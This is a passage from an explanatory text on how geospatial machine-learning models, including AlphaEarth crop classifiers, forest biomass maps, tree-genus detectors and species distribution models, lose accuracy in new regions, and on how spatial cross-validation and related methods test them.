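Here t is the fraction of the year that has passed, c is the average level, and a and b together determine the wave's height and timing. With c = 0.45, a = −0.3 and b = 0, the curve rises from 0.15 at the start of January to 0.75 in early July. The set contains c, a and b, along with the wave's height and timing. A single wave is too smooth to capture small differences between crops that grow in the same months.

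The fourth set is the AlphaEarth embedding, the 64 numbers per pixel and year that the cropland model in Maine also used. No single number has a known meaning. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, trained the network that produces the embeddings to reconstruct satellite images and other environmental data from them, and to match them to Wikipedia articles about the same places.

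In 15 tests by its developers, AlphaEarth cut errors by an average of about 24% compared with the next-best method. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests used training and test data from the same regions and periods, so they could not show how well AlphaEarth's embeddings transfer to other regions or periods.

### Large American fields and tiny Indian ones

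Goyal and colleagues chose five US counties with very different farming. Fresno in California grows orchard and vegetable crops, McLean in Illinois grows mostly corn and soybeans, and Finney in Kansas rotates wheat, sorghum and fallow. Bolivar in Mississippi grows rice and has some land that produces two crops a year, and Lancaster in Nebraska has both irrigated and unirrigated land. The labels for 2017 to 2023 came from the Cropland Data Layer and include its errors. Each of the 6,315 US "fields" is a patch of adjoining pixels with the same crop. The median patch covers 36 hectares and may include several real fields.

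The Indian data cover 3,890 fields that surveyors visited, 94% of them in Uttar Pradesh. They record the crops of one rabi (winter) season, which runs from about November to April. About half the fields grew wheat and a quarter mustard. The median field covers 0.147 hectares. A square of that size is 38 metres wide, or less than four pixels.

### A county left out of training

To test transfer within the United States, the team trained a random forest on four counties and tested it on the fifth, holding out each county in turn. The crops were alfalfa, corn, soybeans and winter wheat. The mean macro F1 was 0.83 with embeddings, between 0.36 and 0.45 with the three engineered sets, and 0.84 with all four sets combined. The embeddings scored lowest in Fresno, at 0.73, but only two of the four crops occur there, so the county scores are not directly comparable.

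Most of the difference came from corn and soybeans. With seasonal curves, the model labelled 42% of the corn as soybeans and 47% of the soybeans as corn. With embeddings, those error rates were 3% and 2%.

To check whether the embeddings had an advantage simply because they contain more numbers, Goyal and colleagues reduced them to the six combinations of those numbers that varied most in the training counties. The reduced embeddings scored 0.85, while all the engineered features together, 15 numbers, scored 0.49. The embeddings therefore contain information about crops that the simple engineered features lose.

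The classifiers transferred better to new years than to new counties. A model trained on embeddings from 2017 to 2021 scored 0.95 on the same fields in 2022 and 2023.

### A label from the wrong year

The held-out-county result depends on matching each image to the crop grown that year. This is easy to get wrong because the dataset stored only one crop label per field, nearly always the 2019 crop, and farmers rotate their crops. If every year's image is paired with the stored label, the label is correct for only 59.5% of field-years overall and 40.7% in 2018 and 2020.

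For example, if a field alternates between corn and soybeans every year and grew corn in 2019, it also grew corn in 2017, 2021 and 2023, and soybeans in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The stored label marks all seven years as corn, so three of the seven labels are wrong. If these errors were random, the factor 1/(1 − 2r)² from the discussion of label noise would be 49, so a developer might need about 49 times as many examples. But the errors are far from random, because every soybean year on this field is labeled corn.

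Classifiers scored a macro F1 of 0.51 when seven-year average embeddings were paired with the stored label, and 0.83 when each year's embedding was paired with that year's crop label. To explain the gap, the team trained models on one random year per field. These scored 0.44 with stored labels in both training and testing, 0.59 when only the test labels were corrected, and 0.83 when the training labels were corrected too. Errors in the test labels therefore made the model's score 0.15 lower than it should have been, while errors in the training labels made the model itself worse and accounted for the other 0.24.

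Correcting the training labels raised the score for the seasonal curves only from 0.45 to 0.46. Even with correct labels, those features barely separated corn from soybeans. Comparing the features using the uncorrected labels would therefore have greatly understated the advantage of the embeddings.

### More counties or cleaner labels

Goyal and colleagues also measured how the embedding model's score changes with the number of training counties and with random label errors. They always tested the model on a county that was not in the training data.

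| Training counties, labels unchanged | Macro F1 | Labels flipped at random, four training counties | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 30% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 20% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.83 | none | 0.83 |

Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the score by 0.06, less than the 0.10 drop from going from four training counties to two. Going down to one county lowered it by 0.34. A team with data from only one or two counties would probably gain more from labelling fields in another county than from rechecking the labels it has. The gain from adding counties shrinks quickly, since the fourth added only 0.02.

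Missing crops are a more likely cause of the loss than the smaller number of training examples that comes with fewer counties. A model trained only on Fresno had no examples of corn or soybeans, so it misclassifies every field of either crop in Illinois. The smaller number of examples is unlikely to explain the loss, because the model trained on one correctly labelled year per field had only a fraction of the rows and still scored 0.83.

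The small effect of flipping labels also applies only to random errors. About 40% of the stored labels were wrong, not much more than in the harshest flipping test, yet training on them lowered the score by 0.24. Before paying for more labels, a team should check that its existing labels are from the same year as the images.

### From one continent to the other

The team tested transfer between continents on maize, rice and wheat, the three crops in both datasets. It trained classifiers on 2021 data from one country and tested them on the other, using no labels from the test country in training.

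| Macro F1 | Within the US | Within India | US to India | India to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Greenness | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Seasonal curves | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Embeddings | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| All four combined | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Always the target's most common crop | – | – | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Goyal and colleagues report that the embeddings retained 16% and 28% of their scores in the training region, while the greenness and seasonal-curve sets retained between 60% and 93%. This measure favors features that score low in the training region. The seasonal curves scored 0.61 in the United States, which was 93% of their score within India, because they scored only 0.66 there when the team tested on separate blocks of land. If the embeddings had also scored 0.61, they would have retained 77%.

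The absolute scores are less encouraging. The last row, calculated from the number of fields of each crop, shows that the embeddings did worse than a model that ignores the images and always names the most common crop. Greenness and seasonal curves clearly beat that model, but almost never identified rice. In India, the seasonal-curve model classified about 84% of fields correctly, compared with 83% for always answering "wheat". It did better in the United States, with about 90% compared with 66% for always answering "maize".

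In the run for which the team published details, the embedding model gave nearly every field in the new country the same label. The US-trained model labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, and the India-trained model labelled every US field as wheat. This can happen when the features differ more between regions than between crops. Suppose one of the 64 numbers lies between 0.1 and 0.3 on American farmland, with maize below 0.2 and wheat above it. If the same number lies between −0.2 and 0 in Uttar Pradesh, the US-trained model will label every field there as maize, even if wheat still has the higher values.

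The team rescaled each region to its own mean and spread, which corrects a simple offset like this, but the embedding scores did not improve. Adjusting for different crop frequencies didn't help either. The relation between the embeddings and the crops therefore seems to differ between the two regions in a more complicated way, as in concept shift. The size of the failure also depends on the classifier. One of the other three reached 0.35 in India with embeddings, but greenness features beat embeddings with all four classifiers in both directions.

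The embeddings' score of 0.98 within the United States overstates how well they recognize crops. A model given only each field's county, and no imagery, scored 0.71 in random folds, because 98% of the rice fields are in Bolivar and 96% of the wheat fields are in Finney. Holding out blocks of land 10 km wide did not lower the 0.98, but other blocks from Bolivar remained in training, so the model could still use the county to predict the crop. The embeddings still transferred poorly to India, where their score of 0.16 was only 19% of the 0.83 they scored in held-out counties.

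### Fifty local fields per class

The team labelled 5, 20 or 50 fields per crop in the new region, then either added these labels to the foreign training data or used them alone. The local labels improved the embedding model quickly, and it did better when trained without the foreign data.

| Embeddings, macro F1 | India, local labels alone | India, with US data added | US, local labels alone | US, with Indian data added |
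|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fields per crop | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 20 fields per crop | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 50 fields per crop | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Across all feature sets, local labels alone did at least as well in 27 of 30 comparisons.

Adding foreign data can make a classifier less accurate because they outnumber the local data and may contradict them. With 50 local fields per crop, the Indian training set had 150 Indian fields and 1,942 American ones. Each decision tree uses the thresholds that best separate the crops in its training fields, so most thresholds suit American farms. If the same embedding corresponds to maize in Illinois and wheat in Uttar Pradesh, the classifier labels the Indian wheat as maize because most of its training examples with that embedding are American.

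Class weighting may have made this worse, although the study did not test it. The random forest gave each crop equal total weight, but the US data had only 46 rice fields, compared with 1,284 maize fields and 612 wheat fields. In the mixed training set, each rice field counted about seven times as much as a wheat field and 14 times as much as a maize field. More than half of the rice fields in that set were Indian, so the model could easily learn to classify too many Indian fields as rice.

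This is evidence against adding foreign labels to the training data, but not against pretraining, because the local models also used AlphaEarth embeddings, which come from a network trained on data from around the world. With camera traps, developers likewise kept the learned features of a broad model and trained a new final layer on local species.

Still, 50 fields per crop will not always be enough. The US scores are high partly because rice and wheat are each concentrated in one county, so recognising the county helps a lot in identifying the crop. The Indian score of 0.64 better indicates what to expect in a difficult region. Five fields per crop with spectral features scored 0.70 there, and 50 fields with all four feature sets scored 0.83.

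Spectral features may have done so well in India because the fields there are small. The team averaged these features within each field's outline but averaged the embeddings over a square 160 metres wide. That square covers 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the area of the median Indian field, so the embeddings mostly describe the land around a typical field.

### A winter crop in a calendar-year layer

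The US and Indian datasets differed in more than location. The US embeddings were averages over squares 320 metres wide, with four times the area of those used in India. The spectral values were in different units, with a median blue reflectance of 0.064 in the US table and 40.5 in the Indian one. The near-zero spectral scores between continents therefore aren't evidence about the spectral features themselves. Rescaling each region separately raised the scores to 0.20 and 0.34.

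The cropping calendars differed too. Indian farmers sowed the surveyed crops in late 2020 and harvested them by April 2021, but the AlphaEarth layer for 2021 covers January to December, so it misses the first half of the season and includes about eight months after the harvest. US farmers also sow winter wheat in autumn, and the embeddings performed worst on that crop in the held-out counties.

A crop classifier can lose much of its accuracy at the same site when its images come from outside the growing season. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a model that classifies crops from three satellite images per site. At eight sites, they compared images from the local growing season with images from outside it. Accuracy was lower outside the season at all eight, falling from 76% to 10%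 at Urbana, Illinois, and from 84% to 36% at Kearney, Nebraska. The model's average confidence at Urbana fell only from 0.78 to 0.57, so a user without local labels might not have noticed how inaccurate it had become.

Kolluru and colleagues also found a more reliable warning sign, the uncertainty of the model's output when averaged over 20 runs with random parts of its final stage switched off. This uncertainty rose at all eight sites.

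The same model averaged 65% accuracy at 12 US sites and 40% at nine European ones. Poor timing and differences between the American and European reference maps may each explain part of that gap.

Timing probably explains part of the embeddings' failure in India, but the 2021 layer contains information about the crops, since a model trained and tested in India scored 0.83 with it. A fairer test would cover the whole season. Brown and colleagues report that the AlphaEarth network can summarise any range of dates, but the released layers cover calendar years. For cover crops, which grow over winter, Ma and colleagues worked around this by joining the layers of two successive years. Researchers could do the same for the Indian fields.

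Much of the engineered features' success also came from the features that record dates. When Goyal and colleagues rescaled each region separately and removed these date features, the greenness scores fell to 0.26 in India and 0.27 in the United States, no better than always naming the most common crop. The dates happened to help with these three crops and two regions, and may not help elsewhere.

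### Embeddings in other regions

Other studies find that AlphaEarth embeddings can transfer badly even when the calendar and averaging window stay the same. Ma and colleagues predicted crop yields in the eastern and western US Corn Belt, using either embeddings or features computed from satellite and weather data. They report r², which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the average. When they tested on combinations of state and year that were absent from training, the two approaches did about equally well for corn, with r² values of 0.78 and 0.80.

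A model trained in the east and tested in the west scored 0.02 with embeddings and 0.66 with the other features. For soybeans, a model trained in the US and tested in Argentina scored −2.13 with embeddings and 0.27 with the other features. Ma and colleagues suggest that terrain, gravity data and Wikipedia text tie the embeddings to particular places.

The loss depends on the task. When Ma and colleagues mapped cover crops, the two approaches transferred about equally well between east and west. Mughees and colleagues describe a test on irrigated cropland in China and the United States whose outcome was closer to the county result. Accuracy was about 95% and stable between years, but the embeddings generalised less well across regions.

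*Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (Tong and Wang, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, with about 300,000 labelled points in eight countries. Besides embeddings and seasonal curves, it tests CropNet, a small network whose input is reflectance in ten bands every five days from May to November.

| Accuracy without local labels | Embeddings | Seasonal curves | Five-day series with CropNet |
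|---|---|---|---|
| France to Belgium | 97% | 81% | 98% |
| France to England | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| US to France | 62% | 52% | 87% |
| France to US | 80% | 53% | 73% |
| France to northeast China | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| US to Queensland, Australia | 46% | 65% | 87% |
| US to Argentina | 29% | 54% | 74% |

Embeddings did well between neighbouring countries and even from France to the United States, so they can transfer across an ocean. The comparison puts embeddings at a disadvantage in the Southern Hemisphere, because Tong and Wang shifted the five-day series by six months to match the southern season but used the embedding for calendar year 2023, which covers parts of two seasons. This mismatch cannot explain the 40% in China, where the summer crops grow within one calendar year.

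The table also shows a weakness in the India study by Goyal and colleagues, which compared the embeddings only with summaries of four to six numbers, or 15 when pooled. CropNet also uses ordinary satellite measurements, but it keeps track of how they change over the season, and it beat the seasonal curves in every test. A richer set of ordinary features might therefore have come closer to the embeddings in the held-out counties. In Senegal, Lisaius and colleagues found almost no difference on a simpler land-cover task, with a macro F1 of 0.87 for AlphaEarth and 0.86 for 1,106 features from ordinary satellite data.

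Pretrained networks that users fine-tune themselves have also done badly on new farmland. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) trained such models in one area of a US state and tested them in another area of the same state. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on the overlap between mapped and true crop areas, averaged over crops. SpectralGPT scored 26 in North Carolina and 7 in California, and found no winter wheat in any of four states. They did not report scores in the training areas, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance came from moving to a new area.

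Varying the training data can recover part of the accuracy lost in new regions, even without local labels. Tong and Wang moved the observation window of their training series earlier or later by up to 30 days, as if farmers had planted at different times. This raised CropNet's accuracy from 73% to 79% when it was trained in France and tested in the United States. The gain was less than one point when it was trained in the United States and tested in Australia, probably because American farms already cover a wide range of climates and planting dates. None of the eight countries has many farms like those in Uttar Pradesh, so it is unknown whether the method would work there.

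## A forest biomass map and the dispute over how to test it

Crop classifiers lost much of their accuracy when researchers moved them to another country. A model can also lose accuracy within the region it was trained on, because field plots cover only part of that region and the model has to predict the rest. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) mapped forest biomass in central Africa. Their model seemed to explain either half of the variation in biomass or very little of it, depending on how they chose the test data.

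The biomass model is a regression model, which predicts a number (here, tonnes of biomass per hectare) instead of a class, but the lesson also applies to classifiers. A random forest predicts a number by averaging training examples with similar features, and predicts a class by majority vote among such examples. Either way, a test example is easy to predict if the training data contain a near-copy of it, such as a neighbouring patch of forest or the next frame from a camera trap.

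### Biomass in central Africa

Governments and researchers use biomass maps to estimate how much carbon forests hold. Two widely used maps of tropical forests had good test scores but show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues suspected that the tests were flawed.

The team had an unusually large set of field data. Forestry crews had measured 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots, spread over 113 logging concessions in five countries. The team estimated the biomass of each plot, with an average error of about 15% for a half-hectare plot, and averaged the plots within each one-square-kilometre pixel. It then dropped pixels with too little forest, fewer than three plots, or signs of clearing or fire, which left 28,225 pixels.

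The model had 36 features. Nine were ten-year averages of data from the MODIS satellite sensor, and 27 described climate, terrain and soil. In the random test, the team withheld a random tenth of the pixels at a time. In the spatial test, the team divided the pixels into 44 geographic clusters, each up to 150 km across, and withheld one cluster at a time. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

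| | r² | Error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random test | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial test | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

Compared with predicting the average, the model reduced error by 31% in the random test but only 5% in the spatial test.

### How nearby test points leak information

Places close together tend to be more alike than places far apart, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Researchers measure it with a variogram, which takes all pairs of points a distance h apart and halves their average squared difference:

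γ(h) = ½ × average of [z(s) − z(s + h)]²

Here z(s) is the biomass at place s. The curve rises with distance and levels off where pairs of points are no more alike than any two points in the region. In central Africa, the curve levelled off at about 120 km for biomass and at about 250 to 500 km for the features.

Suppose a training pixel holds 350 tonnes of biomass per hectare and the test pixel beside it holds 340. Their rainfall, temperature and elevation are almost the same, so the random forest predicts about 350 for the test pixel. The prediction is good even if none of these features affects biomass, because together they indicate where the pixel is. A pixel 200 km away with similar rainfall may hold only 200 tonnes per hectare, and the model has no nearby training pixel on which to base its prediction.

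Two checks support this explanation. A model the team trained to predict a pixel's coordinates from the features was typically off by only about 25 km. A biomass model given only coordinates did about as well as the one given 36 features.

The team also measured how quickly the model's accuracy fell with distance from its training data. For each of 1,000 test pixels, it removed all training pixels within a given radius and retrained the model. The r² fell from 0.50 with no pixels removed to about 0.15 at a radius of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. Removing nearby pixels can also remove the only training examples with a similar climate, so the team used only test pixels whose features stayed within the range of the remaining data. Some of the loss could still have come from new combinations of feature values that were each within that range.

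Modellers often look for spatial patterns in a model's errors, but this check would not have revealed the problem because there were no such patterns after the random test.

Ploton and colleagues found a similar result for a published global map of soil nematodes. Its makers had reported an r² of 0.86 from a random test, but a model based on coordinates alone reached 0.80. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the map's 73 features explain where nematodes live.

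### The case for a random sample of the map

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that such tests can make a map look much worse than it is. They define a map's error over all N of its cells:

map error = √[(1/N) × sum of (predicted − true)²]

Nobody can measure biomass in every cell, but a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection, gives a sound estimate of the map's mean squared error. In the simplest version, field crews measure biomass in cells chosen at random from the whole map, and the team averages the squared errors across those cells.

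Some of these test cells will lie next to training plots, but the estimate is still valid, however strong the spatial autocorrelation is. If 60% of the map lies close to a plot, about 60% of the test cells will too, so the sample contains easy and hard cells in about the same proportions as the map.

To compare methods of estimating a model's error, Wadoux and colleagues needed an area where they knew the biomass everywhere. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, as the truth. They trained random forests on 500 cells with 28 features and compared each method's error estimate with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of training cells.

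| Method | Training cells spread evenly or at random | Training cells in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Cross-validation with geographic clusters | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Removing training cells near each test cell | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | Unbiased | Unbiased |

A rough calculation shows why the third method did so badly. With 500 training cells scattered at random over this area, the average map cell is about 28 km from the nearest one. The test removed all training cells within 350 km, so it measured performance on a much harder task than making the map.

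The Amazon biomass values treated as the truth came from a model that used MODIS data, so they are probably easier to predict from satellite features than field measurements are. The comparison of testing methods still holds, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well satellites can measure biomass.

Probability samples are also hard to get, even for well-studied forests. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* explains that countries follow different inventory protocols and mostly restrict access to their data, so map makers rely on whatever measurements they can find. In central Africa, all the plots came from logging concessions, which are not a random sample of the region's forests.

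### Near the plots and far from them

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which area a score describes. Suppose 60% of a map's cells lie close to field plots, where the error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare, and 40% lie so far away that the model does no better than the average, with an error of 82. The error over the whole map is

√(0.6 × 56.5² + 0.4 × 82²) ≈ 68

A test on a random selection of the plots would give about 56.5, and a test that kept all training plots far from the test locations would give about 82. Each figure is right for only one part of the map. A probability sample of the whole map would give about 68.

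None of these cells lies in a neighbouring country without plots. To estimate the error there, a developer needs either a new sample from that country or a test that withholds areas about as distant and as different from the training plots. Wadoux and colleagues object that it is unclear what it means to validate a model rather than a map. One clear meaning is measuring how well the model predicts in places without field data, which is the meaning that matters for transfer. Ploton and colleagues came close to answering both questions when they used their distance results to map the expected r² across the region.

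A probability sample also doesn't show whether the features contain any information about biomass beyond location. This may not matter for estimating the carbon in a well-surveyed concession, but it matters a great deal for monitoring, because a forest that loses trees keeps its location, climate and soil. A model that relies on those features could produce an accurate map for one year and miss the loss the next. Ploton and colleagues therefore doubt that MODIS models can track subtle changes in dense forest, although they tested only ten-year averages and other uses of the data may work better.

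### Matching the test to the map

Most maps fall between the two extremes, with plots in some areas and large gaps elsewhere. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) propose making the test as difficult as the map requires. They call this prediction-domain adaptive evaluation, where the prediction domain is the area the map covers.

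One method chooses folds so that the distances from test plots to their nearest training plots match the distances from map cells to theirs as closely as possible. Suppose three map cells lie 20, 40 and 60 km from their nearest training plots, while three test plots in a random split lie 5, 10 and 15 km from theirs. Paired in order, the distances differ by 15, 30 and 45 km, and the average difference, 30 km, is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. The software groups the plots into geographic clusters in many different ways, merges the clusters into folds, and keeps the division with the smallest Wasserstein distance. Another method keeps the existing folds and gives more weight to errors on the test plots that best represent the map, much as importance weighting does.

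Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with distance matching and added two layouts, one with some areas left unsampled and one with all training cells outside the mapped region. Matching gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered layouts. Both matching and ordinary spatial cross-validation were too optimistic for the new region, so spatial tests are not always too pessimistic. These tests can only withhold places that resemble some part of the training region, and the new region may not resemble any part of it. Two of the three authors helped develop the matching method, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

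The choice of test can also affect which features a developer keeps. In an example from *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, a model of plant species richness in South America had an r² of 0.71 in a random test and 0.47 in a distance-matched one. Using the matched test to select five of the 11 features raised the matched score to 0.52, while the random score stayed at 0.71. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the same folds were used for selection and scoring, but a developer using only the random test would have seen no sign that the simpler model might be better.

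Some map makers have changed how they test their models. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* trained its biomass models on airborne laser surveys and tested most of them on ten geographic clusters. *STeMP* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting protocol whose software warns users if they have tested a model on randomly selected samples from clustered data.

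### The area of applicability

Even a well-matched cross-validation score is an average, and parts of a map may have conditions unlike any in the training data. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed the area of applicability in *Predicting into unknown space?* to mark the places where the score should hold. It is based on the dissimilarity index, which is a location's distance in feature space to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points. Before measuring these distances, the user scales each feature by its training mean and standard deviation, then multiplies it by its importance, which is how much the model's error grows when the feature's values are shuffled.

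Suppose a new forest pixel differs from its nearest training point by 0.8 standard deviations in rainfall, which has a weight of 3, and by 0.54 in slope, which has a weight of 1. The weighted distance is √(2.4² + 0.54²) = 2.46. Meyer and Pebesma's example has the same distance, and its training points are 2.29 apart on average. The index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07, so the pixel is slightly further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

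To set the threshold, the developer calculates the index for every training point, using the distance to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold. The original 2020 proposal sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. Meyer and Pebesma chose it after running 972 simulations in which they knew the true values. In one simulation the threshold was 0.59, which would exclude a pixel with an index of 1.07. On a scale from 0 to 1, that simulation's cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

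In a variant with clustered training points, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, and withholding whole clusters gave 0.039. Each method also produced its own threshold, and therefore its own area of applicability. The true error was 0.024 inside the smaller area from random cross-validation and 0.043 inside the larger area from withholding clusters, so each score was roughly right for its own area. In the Amazon experiment, Linnenbrink and colleagues likewise found that cross-validation scores were closer to the true error when they excluded cells outside the area of applicability.

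The simulations favoured the method, because Meyer and Pebesma calculated the true values directly from climate variables they also gave the model. Real forests also differ in ways that are missing from the model's features. A forest logged 20 years ago may have the same climate, soil and satellite colours as an untouched one but hold half the biomass, so its dissimilarity index could be zero even though the prediction is badly wrong.

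Concept shift, such as trees having denser wood across a border, causes the same failure. Bad labels are even harder to notice. If the equation that converts tree diameters into biomass is 20% too high for one forest type, the training and test labels are both 20% too high, and the error shows up in neither the score nor the index.

A poor model can also have a large area of applicability, because the area shows where the cross-validation error applies, not where that error is small. Users have to read the map of this area together with the cross-validation error.

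### Counting the training points nearby

The index depends on a single training point, so the CAST software also reports local point density, the number of training points whose distance in feature space falls within the threshold. If two pixels both have an index of 0.4, but one has a single training point within the threshold and the other has 60, the prediction for the second pixel has much more support.

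If all 60 plots come from one logging concession, they may share the same logging history and measurement errors. They would then provide little more information than a few plots would, despite their high density.

In a study of soil fungi, the largest prediction errors tended to occur where samples were sparse. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*, Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of species of ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live on tree roots, in about 12,000 soil samples from Europe and Asia. The 10% of samples with the largest errors accounted for 40% of the total error. These samples had an average of eight others within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest.

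A user has to pick out doubtful predictions before knowing the errors. The 10% of samples with the fewest geographic neighbours accounted for about 17% of the total error, and so did the 10% with the most unusual satellite embeddings. Both measures are better than random selection, which would capture 10%, but they miss most of the error. Local point density in feature space could do better or worse than the geographic count.

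The fungi model's r² also fell from about 0.54 in random tests to about 0.30 when the test samples were only roughly 2 km from the training samples. Dozens of samples often came from an area of about a square kilometre, so a random split leaves many test samples with near neighbours in the training data.

Young and colleagues found that satellite embeddings predicted fungal richness better than climate, soil or land-cover data. But they compared these features using random tests, which are weak evidence of how well the embeddings would predict richness in a new region. In the crop study, embeddings were the best features in held-out counties but among the worst in India. Young and colleagues present the embeddings as useful where field samples exist, not as the basis for a model that extrapolates worldwide.

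### Tree genera in an unseen city

A test that withholds whole areas is still too easy if the areas are too close together. In *A genus-labeled dataset of individual trees outside forests in Baden-Württemberg, Germany*, Grinblat, Tost and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find trees in aerial images and sort them into ten classes, such as maple, oak and conifer. The images have 20 cm resolution and include near-infrared light and height. The labels came from street-level laser surveys in Mannheim, Karlsruhe and Freiburg, and from model predictions that two annotators corrected.

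In one test, the team tested the model on withheld one-square-kilometre tiles from all three cities. In the other, they trained the model on Mannheim and Karlsruhe and tested it in Freiburg.

| | New tiles in the same cities | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 for genus | 0.627 | 0.215 |
| Precision | 0.465 | 0.425 |
| Recall | 0.385 | 0.180 |

The second model was trained on about 15% fewer labelled trees, which is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Freiburg has a different mix of genera, so part of the drop may be label shift. Planting patterns, buildings and the look of the images also differ, and the test cannot separate these causes.

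Recall fell by more than half while precision hardly changed. Grinblat and colleagues suggest that the model relies partly on surroundings typical of its training cities, such as street layout and tree spacing. This would be the same kind of shortcut as the boulder in front of a camera trap. Alternatively, the model may give trees in Freiburg lower scores, so that more of them fall below the cut-off for reporting. Lowering the cut-off there and checking whether recall recovers without many more errors would help distinguish the two explanations.

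The team used the model trained on all three cities to map 16.3 million trees across the state. Most of these trees stand outside the surveyed cities, so the Freiburg result is probably a better guide to the accuracy of their genus labels than the higher score. Small towns and farmland may differ from Freiburg too, however. The first version of the map contained an implausible number of maples, so the team moved every tree labelled as maple with a confidence below 0.50 into a general class for deciduous trees.

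Grinblat and colleagues advise using the genus labels for totals over an area, not for individual trees. Totals are more reliable if the errors are random, because many cancel out. If the model mistakes limes for maples throughout a town, the town's totals for both will be wrong, and correcting them would require a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen trees there.

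## Species distribution models built from uneven records

The forestry crews in central Africa measured the trees in every plot they visited. Most data on where species live are less complete, because people report the plants and animals they see but seldom the ones they looked for and didn't find. Ecologists use these reports to build species distribution models, which relate a species' records to the climate, soil and habitat at each location and estimate how suitable other places are for it. The resulting maps help governments choose areas to protect and anticipate where invasive species could spread.

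The most reliable records come from surveys in which experts list every plant in a plot, so a missing name indicates an absence. Such surveys are expensive and cover little of the world. Large models therefore rely mostly on presence-only data, which record only where someone saw a species. The main source is the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a database that pools records from volunteers, museums and researchers. These records cluster near roads and towns and in rich countries. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an estimate that less than 7% of the world's 5 km grid cells contain any record.

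### Nine visits to one

Suppose two habitats of equal area suit a lizard equally well. Volunteers make 900 visits to the first, which is near a town, and 100 to the second. They report the lizard on one visit in ten, which gives 90 records from the first habitat and 10 from the second.

A presence-only model compares these records with background points, which represent the conditions available to the species. If the developer spreads 1,000 points evenly, 500 fall in each habitat. The first habitat then has 90 records for 500 points, a ratio of 0.18, and the second has 10 for 500, a ratio of 0.02, so a naive model rates the first as nine times as suitable.

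van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, write the rate at which people record species s at place x as

λ_s(x) = α_s(x) × e_s(x)

Here α is how common the species is and e is the observation effort, which includes how often people visit and how readily they notice and report the species. The records give only the product of the two, so a place without records may be unsuitable or unvisited.

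A common correction takes the background points from records of similar species, called the target group. If volunteers report two other reptiles per visit, there are 1,800 background points in the first habitat and 200 in the second. The ratio is now 90/1,800 in one and 10/200 in the other, or 5% in both, and the bias is gone. In general, the species' share of all records at a place is

α_s(x) e(x) / Σ α_i(x) e(x) = α_s(x) / Σ α_i(x)

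where the sum runs over all species in the group. Effort cancels because it is the same for every species.

The correction fails when that assumption is wrong. If tall grass in the second habitat hides half the lizards but none of the other reptiles, the lizard's share there drops to 2.5%. The correction also measures abundance only relative to the other species. If the second habitat has twice as many other reptiles, the lizard's share again drops to 2.5%, although the lizard is just as common as before. The correction can't be used in places with no records.

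Developers try to take background points from records collected in the same way as those of the species they are modelling. *Ghost in the Prairie*, a study of the swift fox, took its background points only from people who had reported at least one swift fox. *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* used reports of other tick species, partly because some groups of people are more likely than others to report ticks.

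*Species Distribution Models for Crop Pollination* describes a way to check for effort bias. Its models predicted where people had recorded any crop pollinator in Great Britain with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.543 for random points (0.5 is guessing), so the pooled records came from particular environments. Recorders may prefer those environments, but pollinators may too, in which case correcting for recording effort would also remove some of the pollinators' real habitat preferences.

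Testing a correction for sampling bias on more records from the same volunteers can be misleading, because an uncorrected model predicts where volunteers go well. Balej, Moudrý and colleagues (2025) warn of this in their bird study, *Species‐observer link and kernel density estimation of background points allow for sampling*. Wightman (2025) tested models of about 700 Canadian vertebrates against independent checklists and range maps, and found that correcting for bias improved them.

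### Three meanings of a missing record

A missing record can mean that the species is absent, that people overlooked it, or that nobody looked. Models that treat all three as absences learn from wrong labels.

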